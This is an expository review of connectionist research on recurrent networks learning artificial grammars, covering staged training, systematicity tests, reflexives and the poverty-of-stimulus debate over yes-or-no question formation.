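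The biased network also avoided learning the embedded grammar twice. A conventional finite-state machine needs two complete copies of the embedded part to enforce the rule, one for strings that begin with T and one for those that begin with P. The network's hidden states for the same embedded letters were similar after either beginning, with a slight difference that recorded the first letter. What it learned about the embedded part in one kind of string could therefore help it with the other.

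Neither paper measured how often English provides such a link, but both argue from examples that it does. In *the dog that chased the cat*, *chased* has the same form whether there is one dog or several. Cleeremans and colleagues point out that *itself* could follow such a verb only if the subject is singular, and *each other* only if it is plural. A listener can therefore use the subject's number to predict the next word well before the main verb.

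### Relative clauses that suit their nouns

Rohde and Plaut took the idea to sentences, using their version of Elman's grammar with 26 vocabulary items and rules about meaning. Only humans can walk something, and the thing they walk must be a dog. Only dogs bark, only humans and cats sing, and only animals bite. These rules always applied within the main clause, but the six classes of the language differed in how many relative clauses had to obey them:

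| Class | Relative clauses that had to suit the noun they modify |
|---|---|
| A | 0% |
| B | 25% |
| C | 50% |
| D | 75% |
| E | 100% |
| N | no rules about meaning anywhere |

*Dog who sings chases cat* can therefore occur in class A but not in class E, where the words after *who* depend more on the noun before it. Number agreement applied throughout all six classes, so even in class A the noun's number helped to predict the next word in clauses like *who sings* and *who sing*. The link was weaker than in class E but not absent.

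Rohde and Plaut tested whether the link affects the benefit of starting small, which Elman had reported in 1993. In each class, they gave half of the networks staged training like Elman's. These networks made five passes through each of three corpora, in which 0%, 25% and 50% of the sentences contained a relative clause, and then eleven passes through a corpus with 75%. The other networks made all 26 passes through the 75% corpus. Rohde and Plaut trained twenty networks for each combination of class and training method, for a total of 240 runs.

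They scored the networks against the ideal predictions. A program combined each language's rules about agreement and meaning into a single probabilistic grammar and calculated the true probability of every possible next word. The score was the divergence between the true probabilities t and the network's outputs a, the sum of t · log(t/a) over all words. It is zero when the two match exactly.

This was a better standard than Elman's estimates of the ideal predictions, which he made by counting. To test this method, Rohde and Plaut made their own estimates from counts over 250,000 sentences of class N. These had a mean cosine of 0.934 with the true probabilities, while their networks' predictions reached 0.992, so the networks were more accurate than the standard Elman would have used to judge them. Counting fails on long sentences because many of them occur only once even in a large corpus.

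Overall, networks trained on complex sentences from the start did better (p < .001), and staged training was not better in any class. The advantage of starting with complex sentences was larger in class E than in class A (p = .005). The average for each condition covered only the best 16 of the 20 networks, so it reflects what each method achieved when training went reasonably well more than how often training went badly.

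Rohde and Plaut also checked whether staged training had taught long-distance relations better while doing worse on everything else. They added up the probability that each network gave to words that could not come next. Networks that had started with complex sentences gave these words less probability at every position from the fifth to the fourteenth, where the relative clauses typically were.

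These results fit the explanation from the letter experiments, but they are less direct evidence for it. After training on complex sentences from the start, the average divergence was 0.068 in class A and 0.092 in class E, so the languages with more links were harder to predict overall. A class E network has more rules to learn, so the total score cannot show whether the links helped it remember the subject's number. Staged training was also a particular handicap in class N, which had no rules about meaning, so the benefit of starting with complex sentences does not depend only on how well relative clauses suit their nouns.

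Rohde and Plaut got a clearer result from a variation on class A that removed every dependency between the main clause and the embedded clause, including number agreement. When a quarter of the final corpus was simple sentences, the two training methods performed equally well, with divergences of 0.079 and 0.080. When every sentence in that corpus was complex, staged training did much better, at 0.064 against 0.105 (p = .015). This was the only condition in which starting small reliably helped. It was also the only one in which the noun before a relative clause did not help predict anything inside it and simple sentences appeared only if the training schedule supplied them.

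### Why starting small was unnecessary

Elman had argued that starting with short sentences lets a network learn simple regularities before difficult ones. Rohde and Plaut reply that a simple recurrent network learns in this order even without starting with short sentences. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had trained a network on Reber's grammar for 1,000 passes, testing it every 50. They compared its predictions with the best predictions possible from the last zero to six letters. In the early tests, the network's predictions were closest to those based on one letter. Later they were closest to those based on two letters and then three, and they approached those based on six only near the end of training.

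A network trained on the full language thus learns links between neighbouring words first and longer ones later, without staged training. Staging may even hinder learning, because the network could develop hidden states that suit simple sentences and then have to reorganise them when relative clauses are introduced. The more informative those clauses are, the more useful evidence is missing from the early stages. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999) extended the conclusion to Elman's other method, limited memory. Neither restriction was necessary, and both became a hindrance as the languages were made more like English.

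They allow that starting small may be necessary in tasks where a network has to retain information across a long stretch of unrelated input. They think natural language differs because the words between two related words are usually related to them as well. Their grammars show what happens if this is so, but establishing how strong the relation is would require counts from real text.

### Training settings as a confound

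None of this explains why Elman's network failed when it received the full language at once. Class N was very similar to his language, and Rohde and Plaut's networks learned it almost perfectly under those conditions. The two projects trained their networks differently:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random, within ±0.001 | random, within ±1.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
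| Momentum | none | 0.9 |
| Output values | independent of each other | always add up to 1 |
| Error measure | squared error | divergence |

The equations of the SRN show how much its starting weights can affect its memory. A difference between two hidden states passes to the next step through the context weights and the squashing function, whose slope is never more than 0.25. With 70 context units and weights of at most 0.001, at most 70 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 1.75% of the difference remains after one word, and about five millionths after three. Elman's network therefore began with practically no memory and had to acquire one through training. With weights of up to 1.0, the limit is far above 100%, so a difference can last from the beginning.

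The error measure also affects how quickly a network corrects a mistake. Suppose the network gives a word an output of 0.01 and that word then occurs. With squared error and independent outputs, the correction is proportional to 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0098. With divergence and outputs that add up to 1, the correction is proportional to 0.99, which is about a hundred times as large.

The learning rates differ less than they seem to. Momentum carries part of each weight change over into the next, and at a momentum of 0.9, repeated changes in the same direction grow to ten times their original size. A learning rate of 0.004 with this momentum is therefore comparable to one of about 0.04 without it.

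Rohde and Plaut tested the settings by training new networks on a closer copy of Elman's language, with settings like his. These networks learned poorly. Those that started with complex sentences had a squared error of 0.088, compared with 0.0042 for networks with the settings in the right-hand column. Settings can therefore determine whether a network learns a language well or barely learns it. Staged training was still worse, with an error of 0.107. The experiment reproduced something like Elman's failure with complex sentences, but not the improvement he got from staged training, and why his staged networks succeeded remains unexplained.

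Elman concluded that a network could not learn this language unless its training data began with simple sentences. Since networks of almost the same design later learned nearly the same language without starting on simple sentences, his result depended on how he had trained his networks. He had tried several settings himself, so failure under a few settings does not rule out success under others. *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* describes how strongly the range of starting weights, the learning rate and momentum can affect whether a network learns a simple logical function, and notes that researchers had overlooked this sensitivity for years.

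In work with synthetic grammars, a network's failure to learn from one corpus is weak evidence about that corpus until the researcher has searched for settings that work. The search should cover every condition in the experiment, because settings that suit one corpus may put another at a disadvantage. Rohde and Plaut searched widely and chose the settings that gave the best results in nearly all conditions. The amount of training can mislead in the same way. In 1989, a network trained on the unbiased letter strings seemed unable to learn the rule, but in 1991 a comparable network mostly learned it.

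Researchers have also trained language models on a curriculum, meaning data presented in a planned order. In the BabyLM Challenge, entrants train models on text meant to resemble what a child receives, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) cites work that used a curriculum. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) examines whether simpler language helps when a model receives it throughout training, and finds no consistent benefit for syntax. Both lines of work use ordinary text, in which researchers cannot set the strength of the link between a noun and its relative clause.

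### Rare sentences and ungrammatical ones

Rohde and Plaut concluded more broadly from their experiments that children might learn the structure of language without detailed innate knowledge of it. Their argument relied on implicit negative evidence, which a network gets from its failed predictions. In a reply, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Marcus (1999) accepts that such networks can sometimes use this evidence but denies that this removes the need for innate mechanisms specific to language.

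Some of his objections concern the lack of comparison with children. Rohde and Plaut did not show that their networks arrive at the same generalisations as children or avoid the kinds of errors that children make, and they did not fit the model to any data from children. He also called the language "a tiny fragment of a simplified version of English", and the network produced no representation of a sentence's meaning or structure. These points limit what the experiments can show about children, but do not affect the comparison between staged and unstaged training.

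Marcus also objects that the network makes no principled distinction between infrequent and ungrammatical sentences. In Rohde and Plaut's language, for example, *boys bites* breaks the agreement rule, while *boys bite* breaks only the rule that the subject of *bite* must be an animal. An English speaker would reject *boys bites* and accept *boys bite*, but neither can occur in a main clause in this language, so the ideal prediction gives both a probability of zero. One of their networks still gave *bite* some probability after *boys*. This may have been a sensible generalisation from other verbs or incomplete learning, but the score counts it as an error either way.

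Rohde later defended implicit negative evidence but in effect conceded part of the point. He argues that a learner can assume that a structure it has not met for a long time is either ungrammatical or too rare to matter. It does not need to know which, because it only has to approximate the language closely. He also expects networks not to treat every unfamiliar sentence as impossible, because words that behave similarly acquire similar internal representations, so what a network learns about one carries over to the others.

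## Tests on word combinations that were absent from training

Rohde expected networks to accept some sentences unlike any in their training data. Researchers can test this by leaving certain word combinations out of the training corpus and then presenting them to the network, as Hobbs and McCoy later did with subjects and verbs in transformers. Much of the early work responded to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks, as researchers usually built and trained them, lack the systematicity of human thought and language. For example, anyone who understands *boy sees girl* and *dog hears cat* also understands *boy hears girl*.

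### New combinations and new positions

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, proposed grading systematicity by how far the test sentences depart from the training sentences. Later studies mostly use two of his grades, in the form he gave them in 1994:

- **Weak systematicity:** the network can process new combinations of words, but training has shown it every word in the position it occupies in the test. An example is learning from *boy sees girl* and *dog chases cat* and then handling *boy chases cat*.
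- **Strong systematicity:** the network can also process words in positions they never occupied in training. An example is handling *girl sees boy* when *girl* has never been a subject and *boy* has never been an object. The 1994 definition requires this inside embedded clauses as well.

Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic, meaning that they can use a word in a grammatical position where they have never heard it. For example, a child who learns the word *otter* from *this is an otter* may soon say *this otter is chasing the other one*, without having heard *otter* as a subject.

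He also showed that an ordinary random split of the data tests only the weak kind. Mark St. John and James McClelland had trained a network to produce the meanings of sentences built from ten nouns and ten verbs. The network saw 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences in training and got 97% of the other 250 right. Each noun fills a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. Training would have missed a noun in one position only if all 200 of those sentences had landed among the 250 test sentences, which is extremely unlikely in a random draw.

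### Marcus's argument and Elman's answer

In *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued that choosing better training sentences would not solve the problem. People extend universal rules to arbitrary new items, and to do the same, a network would have to generalise outside the space of its training examples. He held that the popular kinds of network cannot do this, and that a design that manipulates symbols might be the remedy.

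In *Relations between Variables*, Marcus (2003) illustrates the problem with a copying task. A network learns to reproduce 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and is then tested on 1111. A person would probably answer 1111. But every training string ends in 0, so training has only pushed the network's last output unit towards 0.

He ran a similar test with sentences. As Frank and Petty (2020) describe in *Sequence-to-Sequence Networks Learn the Meaning of Reflexive Anaphora*, he trained a simple recurrent network (SRN) on sentences such as *a rose is a rose* and *a mountain is a mountain*. After *a book is a*, the network did not predict *book*. Frank and Petty find this result unconvincing because *book* had never occurred in training and had its own input and output units, so the network had no way to learn which output unit went with that input.

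A second version avoids this objection. The network also learned sentences like *the bee sniffs the lilac*, so *lilac* was a familiar word, but it still did not predict *lilac* after *a lilac is a*. During training, some other noun had always followed *a … is a*, and each correction had lowered the output for *lilac* in that context. Marcus suggested that the two sentence frames are separate functions, each with its own training space. In *The Acquisition of Anaphora by Simple Recurrent Networks*, Robert Frank, Donald Mathis and William Badecker (2013) reply that nobody has shown that a network divides its task the way the experimenter would.

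Elman answered Marcus in 1998, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He distinguished inputs that a network cannot perceive, such as a word with its own untrained input unit, from familiar words in new contexts. He considered failure on the first kind harmless, and compared it to the failure of cats raised without horizontal stripes to develop neurons that respond to them.

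Elman ran a new simulation to test familiar words in new contexts. Its grammar allowed 1,030 sentences, in which only humans could talk to someone or be talked to. He chose a corpus of 1,000 sentences in which *boy* was never the object of a verb. After 1,000 and 5,000 training steps, the network gave *boy* little weight as a continuation of *the girl talks to*. After 10,000 steps, it predicted *boy* there, although no training sentence had *boy* in that position.

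Elman attributes this to the many other contexts that *boy* shared with *girl*, *Sue* and *Bob*, such as being the subject of *eat* and *give*. The hidden states that followed these words were similar, so *boy* came to behave like the others. This evidence is indirect because it concerns *boy* as an input, while the test concerned *boy* as an output, and the network uses separate weights for the two.

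With much more training, the network stopped predicting *boy* as an object, because its failed predictions served as implicit negative evidence. Whether this network generalised therefore depends on when the researcher tested it. The simulation also concerned only one word.

### Four groups of words that never mix

Van der Velde, van der Voort van der Kleij and de Kamps (2004), in *Lack of combinatorial productivity in language processing with simple recurrent networks*, designed a broader test of the weak kind. They point out that a simple structure with six content words, such as *John loves dogs and Mary loves cats*, gives 10¹⁸ sentences if each of the six has 1,000 options. No learner can hear more than a tiny fraction of them, so a model of human language has to recombine familiar words.

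Their language had eight nouns, eight verbs, *who* and a full stop, which the network read as a word. They divided the nouns and verbs into four groups:

| Group | Nouns | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *boy, girl* | *sees, hears* |
| 2 | *dog, cat* | *chases, kicks* |
| 3 | *Clarice, Anthony* | *follows, loves* |
| 4 | *boss, clerk* | *obeys, dislikes* |

Sentences had one of three structures: simple (*boy sees girl*), right-branching (*boy sees girl who hears girl*) or centre-embedded (*boy who girl hears sees girl*). The training corpus contained every sentence whose nouns and verbs all came from one group. These 32 simple and 256 complex sentences were just under 0.44% of the 66,048 possible sentences. Training therefore included *boy sees girl* and *dog chases cat*, but never *boy chases* or *chases girl*. This prevents the network from achieving weak systematicity merely by learning which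 word can follow which. Frank, Mathis and Badecker point out that such learning is enough to process any new sentence whose adjacent pairs are all familiar.

The researchers trained ten networks and measured the share of output that went to words of the wrong category. This share averaged 0.061 on training sentences and rose to 0.250, 0.273 and 0.309 on sentences that mixed two, three and four groups, respectively.

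The errors resembled those of a network that uses only the last word. In the complex training sentences, a verb is followed by a noun three times in four and by another verb one time in four. Such a network would therefore have an error of 0.25 after a verb when the next word should be a noun, and 0.75 when it should be another verb. The errors on mixed sentences roughly followed this pattern. The errors were also similar when the researchers replaced the beginning of the sentence with seven random words.

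One possible objection was that no training sentence had combined words from different groups. Van der Velde and colleagues therefore trained new networks on sentences that did, such as *boy sees girl*, *dog hears cat*, *boy follows cat* and *dog loves girl*, but withheld the pairs *boy hears* and *hears girl*. These networks also did poorly on *boy hears girl*. The team concluded that SRNs cannot handle the productivity of human language, and that a better training method would not help because the networks had learned the training sentences almost perfectly. But many settings of the weights can fit the same training sentences and still give different results on new ones, so perfect training performance does not show how another network would generalise.

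### A score with a meaningful zero

Stefan Frank (2006), in *Learn more by training less*, objected that the 2004 study never defined failure. Its networks did worse on mixed sentences than on training sentences, but they may still have done better than a network that does not generalise at all. Frank used the same language and introduced a score that is zero for such a network.

Let *a* be the total output that the network gives to all grammatical next words. Let *p* be the total probability of those words for a predictor that has learned the training corpus perfectly but uses only the current word. The score is:

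(a − p) / p if a ≤ p

(a − p) / (1 − p) if a > p

The score is 1 if all the output goes to grammatical words, 0 if the network does no better than the last-word predictor, and −1 if all the output goes to ungrammatical words.

Only a noun is grammatical after the new beginning *boy chases*. Frank's corpus had four complex sentences for every simple one, so ten typical sentences include two simple, four right-branching and four centre-embedded ones. They contain 18 verbs, of which 14 precede a noun and 4 precede another verb. The last-word predictor therefore gives nouns *p* = 14/18, or about 0.78. If the network gives them 0.90, its score is (0.90 − 14/18) / (1 − 14/18) = 0.55.

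The same raw error can produce very different scores at different points in a sentence. A network that puts 22% of its output on the wrong words scores 0 after *boy chases* but 0.71 after *boy who clerk chases*, where a verb must follow and the last-word predictor gives verbs a probability of only 0.22.

Frank first tested networks with 20 recurrent units and an 18-word vocabulary, as in the 2004 study, on the hardest mixtures of groups. Their average score was above 0.997 at every point in the training sentences. It was much lower on the test sentences, especially after the third word of simple sentences and the fourth word of complex ones, but even there it was significantly above zero. In 61.7% of the complex test sentences, the score was positive at every word. Van der Velde and colleagues had called similar results a failure, and Frank called them limited weak systematicity.

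A positive score is still a modest achievement, because Frank's baseline uses only adjacent words, and a network could score above it by learning associations between words two positions apart. The 2004 study had already suggested that networks had learned such associations, after finding that they did slightly better on some mixed sentences than after random words.

A network could also learn this grammar without recognising *chases* as a verb. In all three structures the third word is a noun, and in both complex ones the fifth is a verb and the sixth a noun. A network could predict every category correctly by counting the words since the last full stop and remembering whether the second word was *who*. Optional adjectives before the nouns would have broken this link between position and category.

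### Larger vocabularies and untrained connections

Frank then varied the number of recurrent units from 10 to 100 and the vocabulary from 18 to 42 words, training ten networks for each combination. Performance on test sentences improved up to about 40 units and then declined. He attributes the decline to overfitting. A large network has enough weights to store the training sentences individually, so it can predict them without learning anything more general.

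A larger vocabulary helped slightly but reliably. Frank's explanation is that the more words there are, the more a network gains by treating nouns alike instead of learning about each one separately. But the number of different training sentences also rose, from 288 with an 18-word vocabulary to 25,500 with a 42-word vocabulary. The proportion of possible sentences that appeared in training hardly changed, falling from 0.44% to 0.40%. Elman's 1998 results suggest that the variety of training sentences itself matters. When he trained networks for equally long on corpora of different sizes, the networks trained on more sentences predicted better, even for words that occurred equally often in all the corpora.

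If overfitting was the problem, a network with a large memory but few adjustable weights should do better. Frank tried an echo state network, whose recurrent connections keep their random starting weights throughout training. He set 85% of these weights to zero and scaled the rest so that traces of earlier words fade gradually. Training adjusted only the layers after the recurrent one. With a 42-word vocabulary, an SRN with n recurrent units has n² + 53n + 472 adjustable weights, while an echo state network has 10n + 472.

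| Network | Recurrent units | Vocabulary | Adjustable weights | Complex test sentences with a positive score at every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | 20 | 18 | 1,188 | 61.7% |
| SRN | 40 | 42 | 4,192 | 84.2% |
| Echo state | 20 | 18 | 408 | 28.1% |
| Echo state | 100 | 42 | 1,472 | 89.0% |
| Echo state | 1,530 | 42 | 15,772 | 93.3% |

The largest echo state network had as many adjustable weights as an SRN with 100 units but showed no sign of overfitting. Its average scores on the three kinds of test sentence were between 0.96 and 0.98. The comparison changes two things at once, though, because the echo state network's recurrent units were also linear, meaning that they did not squash their values into a fixed range. In preliminary tests, Frank found that squashing units did much worse.

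*Strong Systematicity in Sentence Processing by an Echo State Network* reports that a network passed a test of strong systematicity. In training, some nouns occurred only as subjects and others only as objects, and the test sentences reversed these roles. An echo state network's recurrent connections are untrained, which does not help with every grammar. Tepper and colleagues studied one such network that could not fully learn dependencies across varying distances.

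A finding that a network "does not generalise" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, the vocabulary and the size of the network. An SRN with 20 units and 18 words seems to fail when measured by raw error. Much the same behaviour counts as partial success when compared with a last-word baseline, and the network performs better with 40 units and 42 words. A researcher who had tried only 100 units would have underestimated what SRNs can do.

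The 2004 team kept its conclusion, and van der Velde and de Kamps (2008) repeated it. Part of their argument does not depend on the score. A network can predict that a noun will follow *cat chases* without representing who chases whom, because *cat chases mouse* and *mouse chases cat* have the same sequence of word categories.

### Reflexives and pronouns

Frank, Mathis and Badecker gave SRNs a task that depends on who did what. As the network read each word, it had to output a symbol for that word's meaning. The symbol for *Mary* or *sees* was always the same, but the symbol for *herself* depended on the subject, so it stood for Mary in *Mary sees herself* and Alice in *Alice sees herself*. The grammar included names of both genders, reflexives, pronouns and relative clauses inside relative clauses, as in *John who sees Alice who visits Harold admires himself*.

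The networks interpreted reflexives fairly well. Their average accuracy was 77%, even under a strict criterion that required an output above 0.8 for the correct person. They did badly on pronouns. People whom the grammar excluded as referents received an average output of 0.292, while the three possible referents, who should each have received 0.333, got 0.287.

The successes with reflexives depended partly on word order. In the sentence about John, the string *Harold admires himself* appears to make Harold the one admired, although the subject of *admires* is John. Such strings led the networks to make errors that people do not make. The networks also represented different sentence types differently, which made it harder for them to apply what they had learned in one type to another. Elman's method of starting with a limited memory did not help with sentence types withheld from training.

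The researchers also withheld particular names as antecedents, the nouns that reflexives refer back to. The training data could include many sentences about a person, but none in which that person was the subject of a verb followed by a reflexive. Unlike *book* in Marcus's test, the name and its symbol both occurred elsewhere in training. According to Frank and Petty, no network interpreted any of the test sentences correctly. Using fewer hidden units, which should reduce overfitting, made no difference.

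Frank and Petty returned to the problem with a simpler grammar that had no relative clauses or pronouns, but whose vocabulary included 26 names. One network read the whole sentence before a second network produced its meaning, so the model no longer had to produce output as it read each word. They compared SRNs with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory. Some versions had attention, which lets the second network use individual words of the input. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on sentences like *Alice sees herself*.

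| Withheld from training | SRN | SRN with attention | LSTM | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice* with *herself* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the same, and *Alice sees Alice* | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| all sentences with *Alice* as the subject of a verb with an object | 0% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| *Alice* with *herself*, and all sentences with *Alice* as an object | 3% | 94% | 23% | 100% |

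Even the plain SRN could generalize the meaning of *herself* to a new antecedent, *Alice*, but only if *Alice* had appeared in enough other positions in training. Plain SRNs became much less accurate when few female names occurred with *herself* in training, while LSTMs remained nearly perfect with only one. The two projects differ in vocabulary, grammar and network design, so it is unclear which difference explains why networks failed completely in one and succeeded in the other.

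In Frank and Petty's grammar, the subject is the only noun before the reflexive, so their networks could have learned to copy either the subject or the preceding noun. The two rules give different answers for *the student near the teacher sees herself*, and Frank and Petty leave open which one their networks would follow.

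## Question formation in recurrent networks trained on data that fit two rules

Since the 1960s, linguists have argued about a similar ambiguity between two rules in English yes-or-no questions. To turn *the man is hungry* into *Is the man hungry?*, a speaker moves the auxiliary, a helping verb such as *is*, *can* or *does*, to the front. Two rules describe this:

- the hierarchical rule: move the main clause's auxiliary to the front
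- the linear rule: move the first auxiliary to the front

The results differ only if another auxiliary comes before the main clause's own. From *the man who is hungry is ordering dinner*, the hierarchical rule produces *Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?* The linear rule produces the ungrammatical *Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?*

### Chomsky's argument and the deciding sentences

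The linguist Noam Chomsky used this example to argue that children have innate knowledge of grammar. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, by Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, sets out his argument from the poverty of the stimulus in steps. Children form such questions correctly, which requires the hierarchical rule. The sentences they hear do not rule out the linear rule, which is also simpler because it makes no reference to clauses. Children must therefore have some further knowledge that leads them to the hierarchical rule. Chomsky took this to be an innate principle that syntactic rules depend on structure.

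Perfors and colleagues point out that the last step also assumes that children could not have learned the principle itself from the rest of the language. They argue that an ideal learner could learn it. In Pearl's (2021) shorter version of the argument, the stimulus is poor when the data contain an ambiguity that the learner cannot resolve from the data alone.

Much of the evidence about children comes from a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama. Children aged three to five did not make the error that the linear rule predicts, although they often produced an extra auxiliary, as in *Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?* Ben Ambridge and colleagues later found that six- and seven-year-olds occasionally ask questions like *Can the boy who run fast can jump high?*, which fits the linear rule.

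Chomsky also claimed that a person could go through life without hearing a sentence that decides between the rules. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, replied with everyday examples such as *Will those who are coming raise their hands?* Even *If you don't need this, can I have it?* counts, because *don't* comes before *can* but stays in place. They found at least five sentences that decide between the rules among the first 500 questions in the *Wall Street Journal*. They argued only that linguists had not shown the evidence to be missing, and left open whether language learning requires innate knowledge.

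Because newspapers are a poor guide to what toddlers hear, Legate and Yang (2002) searched transcripts of speech to two children in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*. They found 14 sentences that decide between the two rules among 20,651 questions to one child and 4 among 8,889 to the other, or about 0.07% and 0.05%. None was a yes-or-no question. They estimated that such sentences would have to make up about 1.2% for children to learn the rule from them, based on a comparison with another part of English grammar that children learn. Direct evidence is therefore very rare, and children may instead learn the rule from indirect evidence in other kinds of sentence.

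### Word pairs and an accident of English

Lewis and Elman (2001), in *A Connectionist Investigation of Linguistic Arguments from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, removed all the direct evidence. They based their grammar's mix of sentence types on transcripts of speech to twelve children. Relative clauses could occur at the end of a question, as in *does the little girl like the boy who is smiling?*, but never inside its subject. A simple recurrent network (SRN) learned to predict the next word in three successive corpora of 50,000 sentences, with relative clauses becoming more frequent.

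The trained network had fairly low errors throughout *Is the boy who is smoking crazy?* but a large error at *smoking* in *Is the boy who smoking is crazy?*, and that error grew from one stage of training to the next. This contrast is weak evidence for the hierarchical rule, because *who smoking* never occurred in training and the preceding word alone is enough to reject *smoking*. The network's prediction of an adjective after *smoking* in the first question is stronger evidence, since no training sentence had an adjective in that position. But the network also continued to give some weight to an auxiliary there, as in *is the boy who is smoking is*, which resembles the children's error.

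Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen tested how well word pairs do by themselves, without a neural network. Their *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* estimates the probability of a word *w* after a word *v* as:

P(w | v) = ½ · c(vw) / c(v) + ½ · c(w) / N

Here c is the number of times a word or pair occurs in the corpus, and N is the total number of words. The second term gives some probability to pairs that never occur. The probability of a sentence is the product of these values.

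The corpus contained 10,082 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children between 13 and 21 months old, but no questions that would distinguish the two rules. The model still gave the grammatical question the higher probability in 95 of 100 test pairs. A version that used the two preceding words did so in 92. In the later *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, the two researchers concluded that children's input contains enough indirect evidence to distinguish grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones.

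Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment and then traced where the success came from. Their model was right in 87 of 100 pairs. One pair was *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* and *Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* These differ in three word pairs each, whose probabilities per 100,000 were:

| Version | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
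|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | *who is*: 134.84 | *is crying*: 0.04 | *crying hurt*: 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | *who crying*: 0.04 | *crying is*: 7.18 | *is hurt*: 0.03 |

The small values cancel out, leaving only the values for *who is* and *crying is*. The grammatical question is about 19 times as probable (134.84 / 7.18). Every grammatical test sentence contained either *who is* or *that is*, and these two word pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 successes.

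In the training corpus, the word pairs *who is* and *that is* never occurred in relative clauses. All 12 cases of *who is* came from questions like *Who is in there?*, and all 23 cases of *that is* came from statements like *That is a rose.* The model succeeded because the English relative pronouns *who* and *that* happen to have the same form as a question word and a demonstrative. In some other languages, such as Finnish and Hebrew, relative pronouns resemble no other word.

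Kam and colleagues confirmed this by relabelling the relative pronouns as *who-rel* and *that-rel* in both the corpus and the test sentences. They also tried other kinds of question:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind of question | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative pronouns relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by *the* | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| *Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?* | 35% | 15% | 50% |
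| *Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?* | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Similar questions in Dutch | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The relabelling shows why a cue has to be isolated. The 87% success rate seemed to show that the corpus contained indirect evidence about the structure of questions, until the researchers removed a single coincidence and left the rest of the corpus unchanged. They do not claim that all indirect evidence fails this way, since their corpus was small and stronger models might find better cues in it. But Reali and Christiansen had tested their own stronger models only on the kind of question that a model can get right using the word pairs *who is* and *that is*.

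### From predicting questions to forming them

Another drawback of word prediction as a test is that a network can predict the words of a question without representing how the question relates to its statement, which is what the two rules describe. In *Transformational Networks*, Frank and Mathis (2007) therefore trained an SRN to turn statements into questions. The network read a statement followed by one of two cue words, which determined whether it had to repeat the statement or produce the corresponding question.

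The 100,000 training examples included statements with a relative clause in the subject, but the network was only trained to repeat them. Frank and Mathis withheld the question task for these sentences because the two rules produce different questions from them. On the sentence types it had been trained to turn into questions, the network made hardly any errors except for confusing words of the same class. On the withheld type, it never produced the right sequence of word classes. It usually produced a well-formed question of a type found in training that kept either the length or some of the words of the statement.

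Such output fits neither rule, so Frank and Mathis looked at the first word alone. For *a boy who can love some lizards must cough*, a network with the hierarchical rule should begin the question with *must* and one with the linear rule with *can*. The correct auxiliary received an average output of 0.45 over 161 test sentences, but almost zero when it was *can*. The network also did badly when the relative clause had no auxiliary. Under either rule, the choice of auxiliary should not matter. Frank and Mathis concluded that SRNs can learn structural information but have trouble ignoring other information, and that Chomsky's argument still stood.

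### Adding agreement as a cue

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) repeated the experiment on a larger scale with newer networks. They generated 120,000 training sentences from a grammar with 66 words and assigned each sentence to one of the two tasks. The examples below use auxiliaries from one of their two languages.

| Type of sentence | Repeat it | Turn it into a question |
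|---|---|---|
| *the newts do see my yak by the zebra* | training | training |
| *the newts do see my yak who does fly* | training | training |
| *the newts who don't fly do see my yak* | training | withheld for the test |

The repetition task matters because a network that had never met a subject with a relative clause could reasonably treat such subjects as impossible.

As in Frank and Petty's models, one recurrent network (the encoder) read the whole sentence and a second (the decoder) produced the output. McCoy and colleagues tested three kinds of recurrent unit, each with and without attention: the SRN, the LSTM, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of its previous state to keep at every step.

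They also compared two languages. In one, the auxiliaries were *can*, *could*, *will* and *would*, which have the same form with any subject. In the other, they were *do*, *don't*, *does* and *doesn't*, which must agree with the subject. This agreement was evidence that at least one rule of the language depends on structure. In *the walruses that the newt does confuse do high_five your peacocks*, for example, *do* agrees with *walruses* and not with the closer *newt*. The training data still contained no direct evidence about which auxiliary to move.

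The team trained 1,200 networks, using 100 random starts for each of the six designs in each of the two languages. They scored the first word of the question because even the best design got only about 13% of the withheld questions exactly right. For every design, the networks chose the main clause's auxiliary significantly more often in the language with agreement (p < 0.01). The test sentences had two different auxiliaries that both agreed with the subject, such as *do* and *don't*, so agreement alone could not identify the right one.

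Chance accuracy differs between the two languages, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. A network that guessed among auxiliaries of the right number would be correct half the time in the agreement language, while one that guessed among the four forms in the other language would be correct a quarter of the time. This could explain part of the difference for SRNs, which often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. GRUs and LSTMs almost always chose one of the two auxiliaries in the statement.

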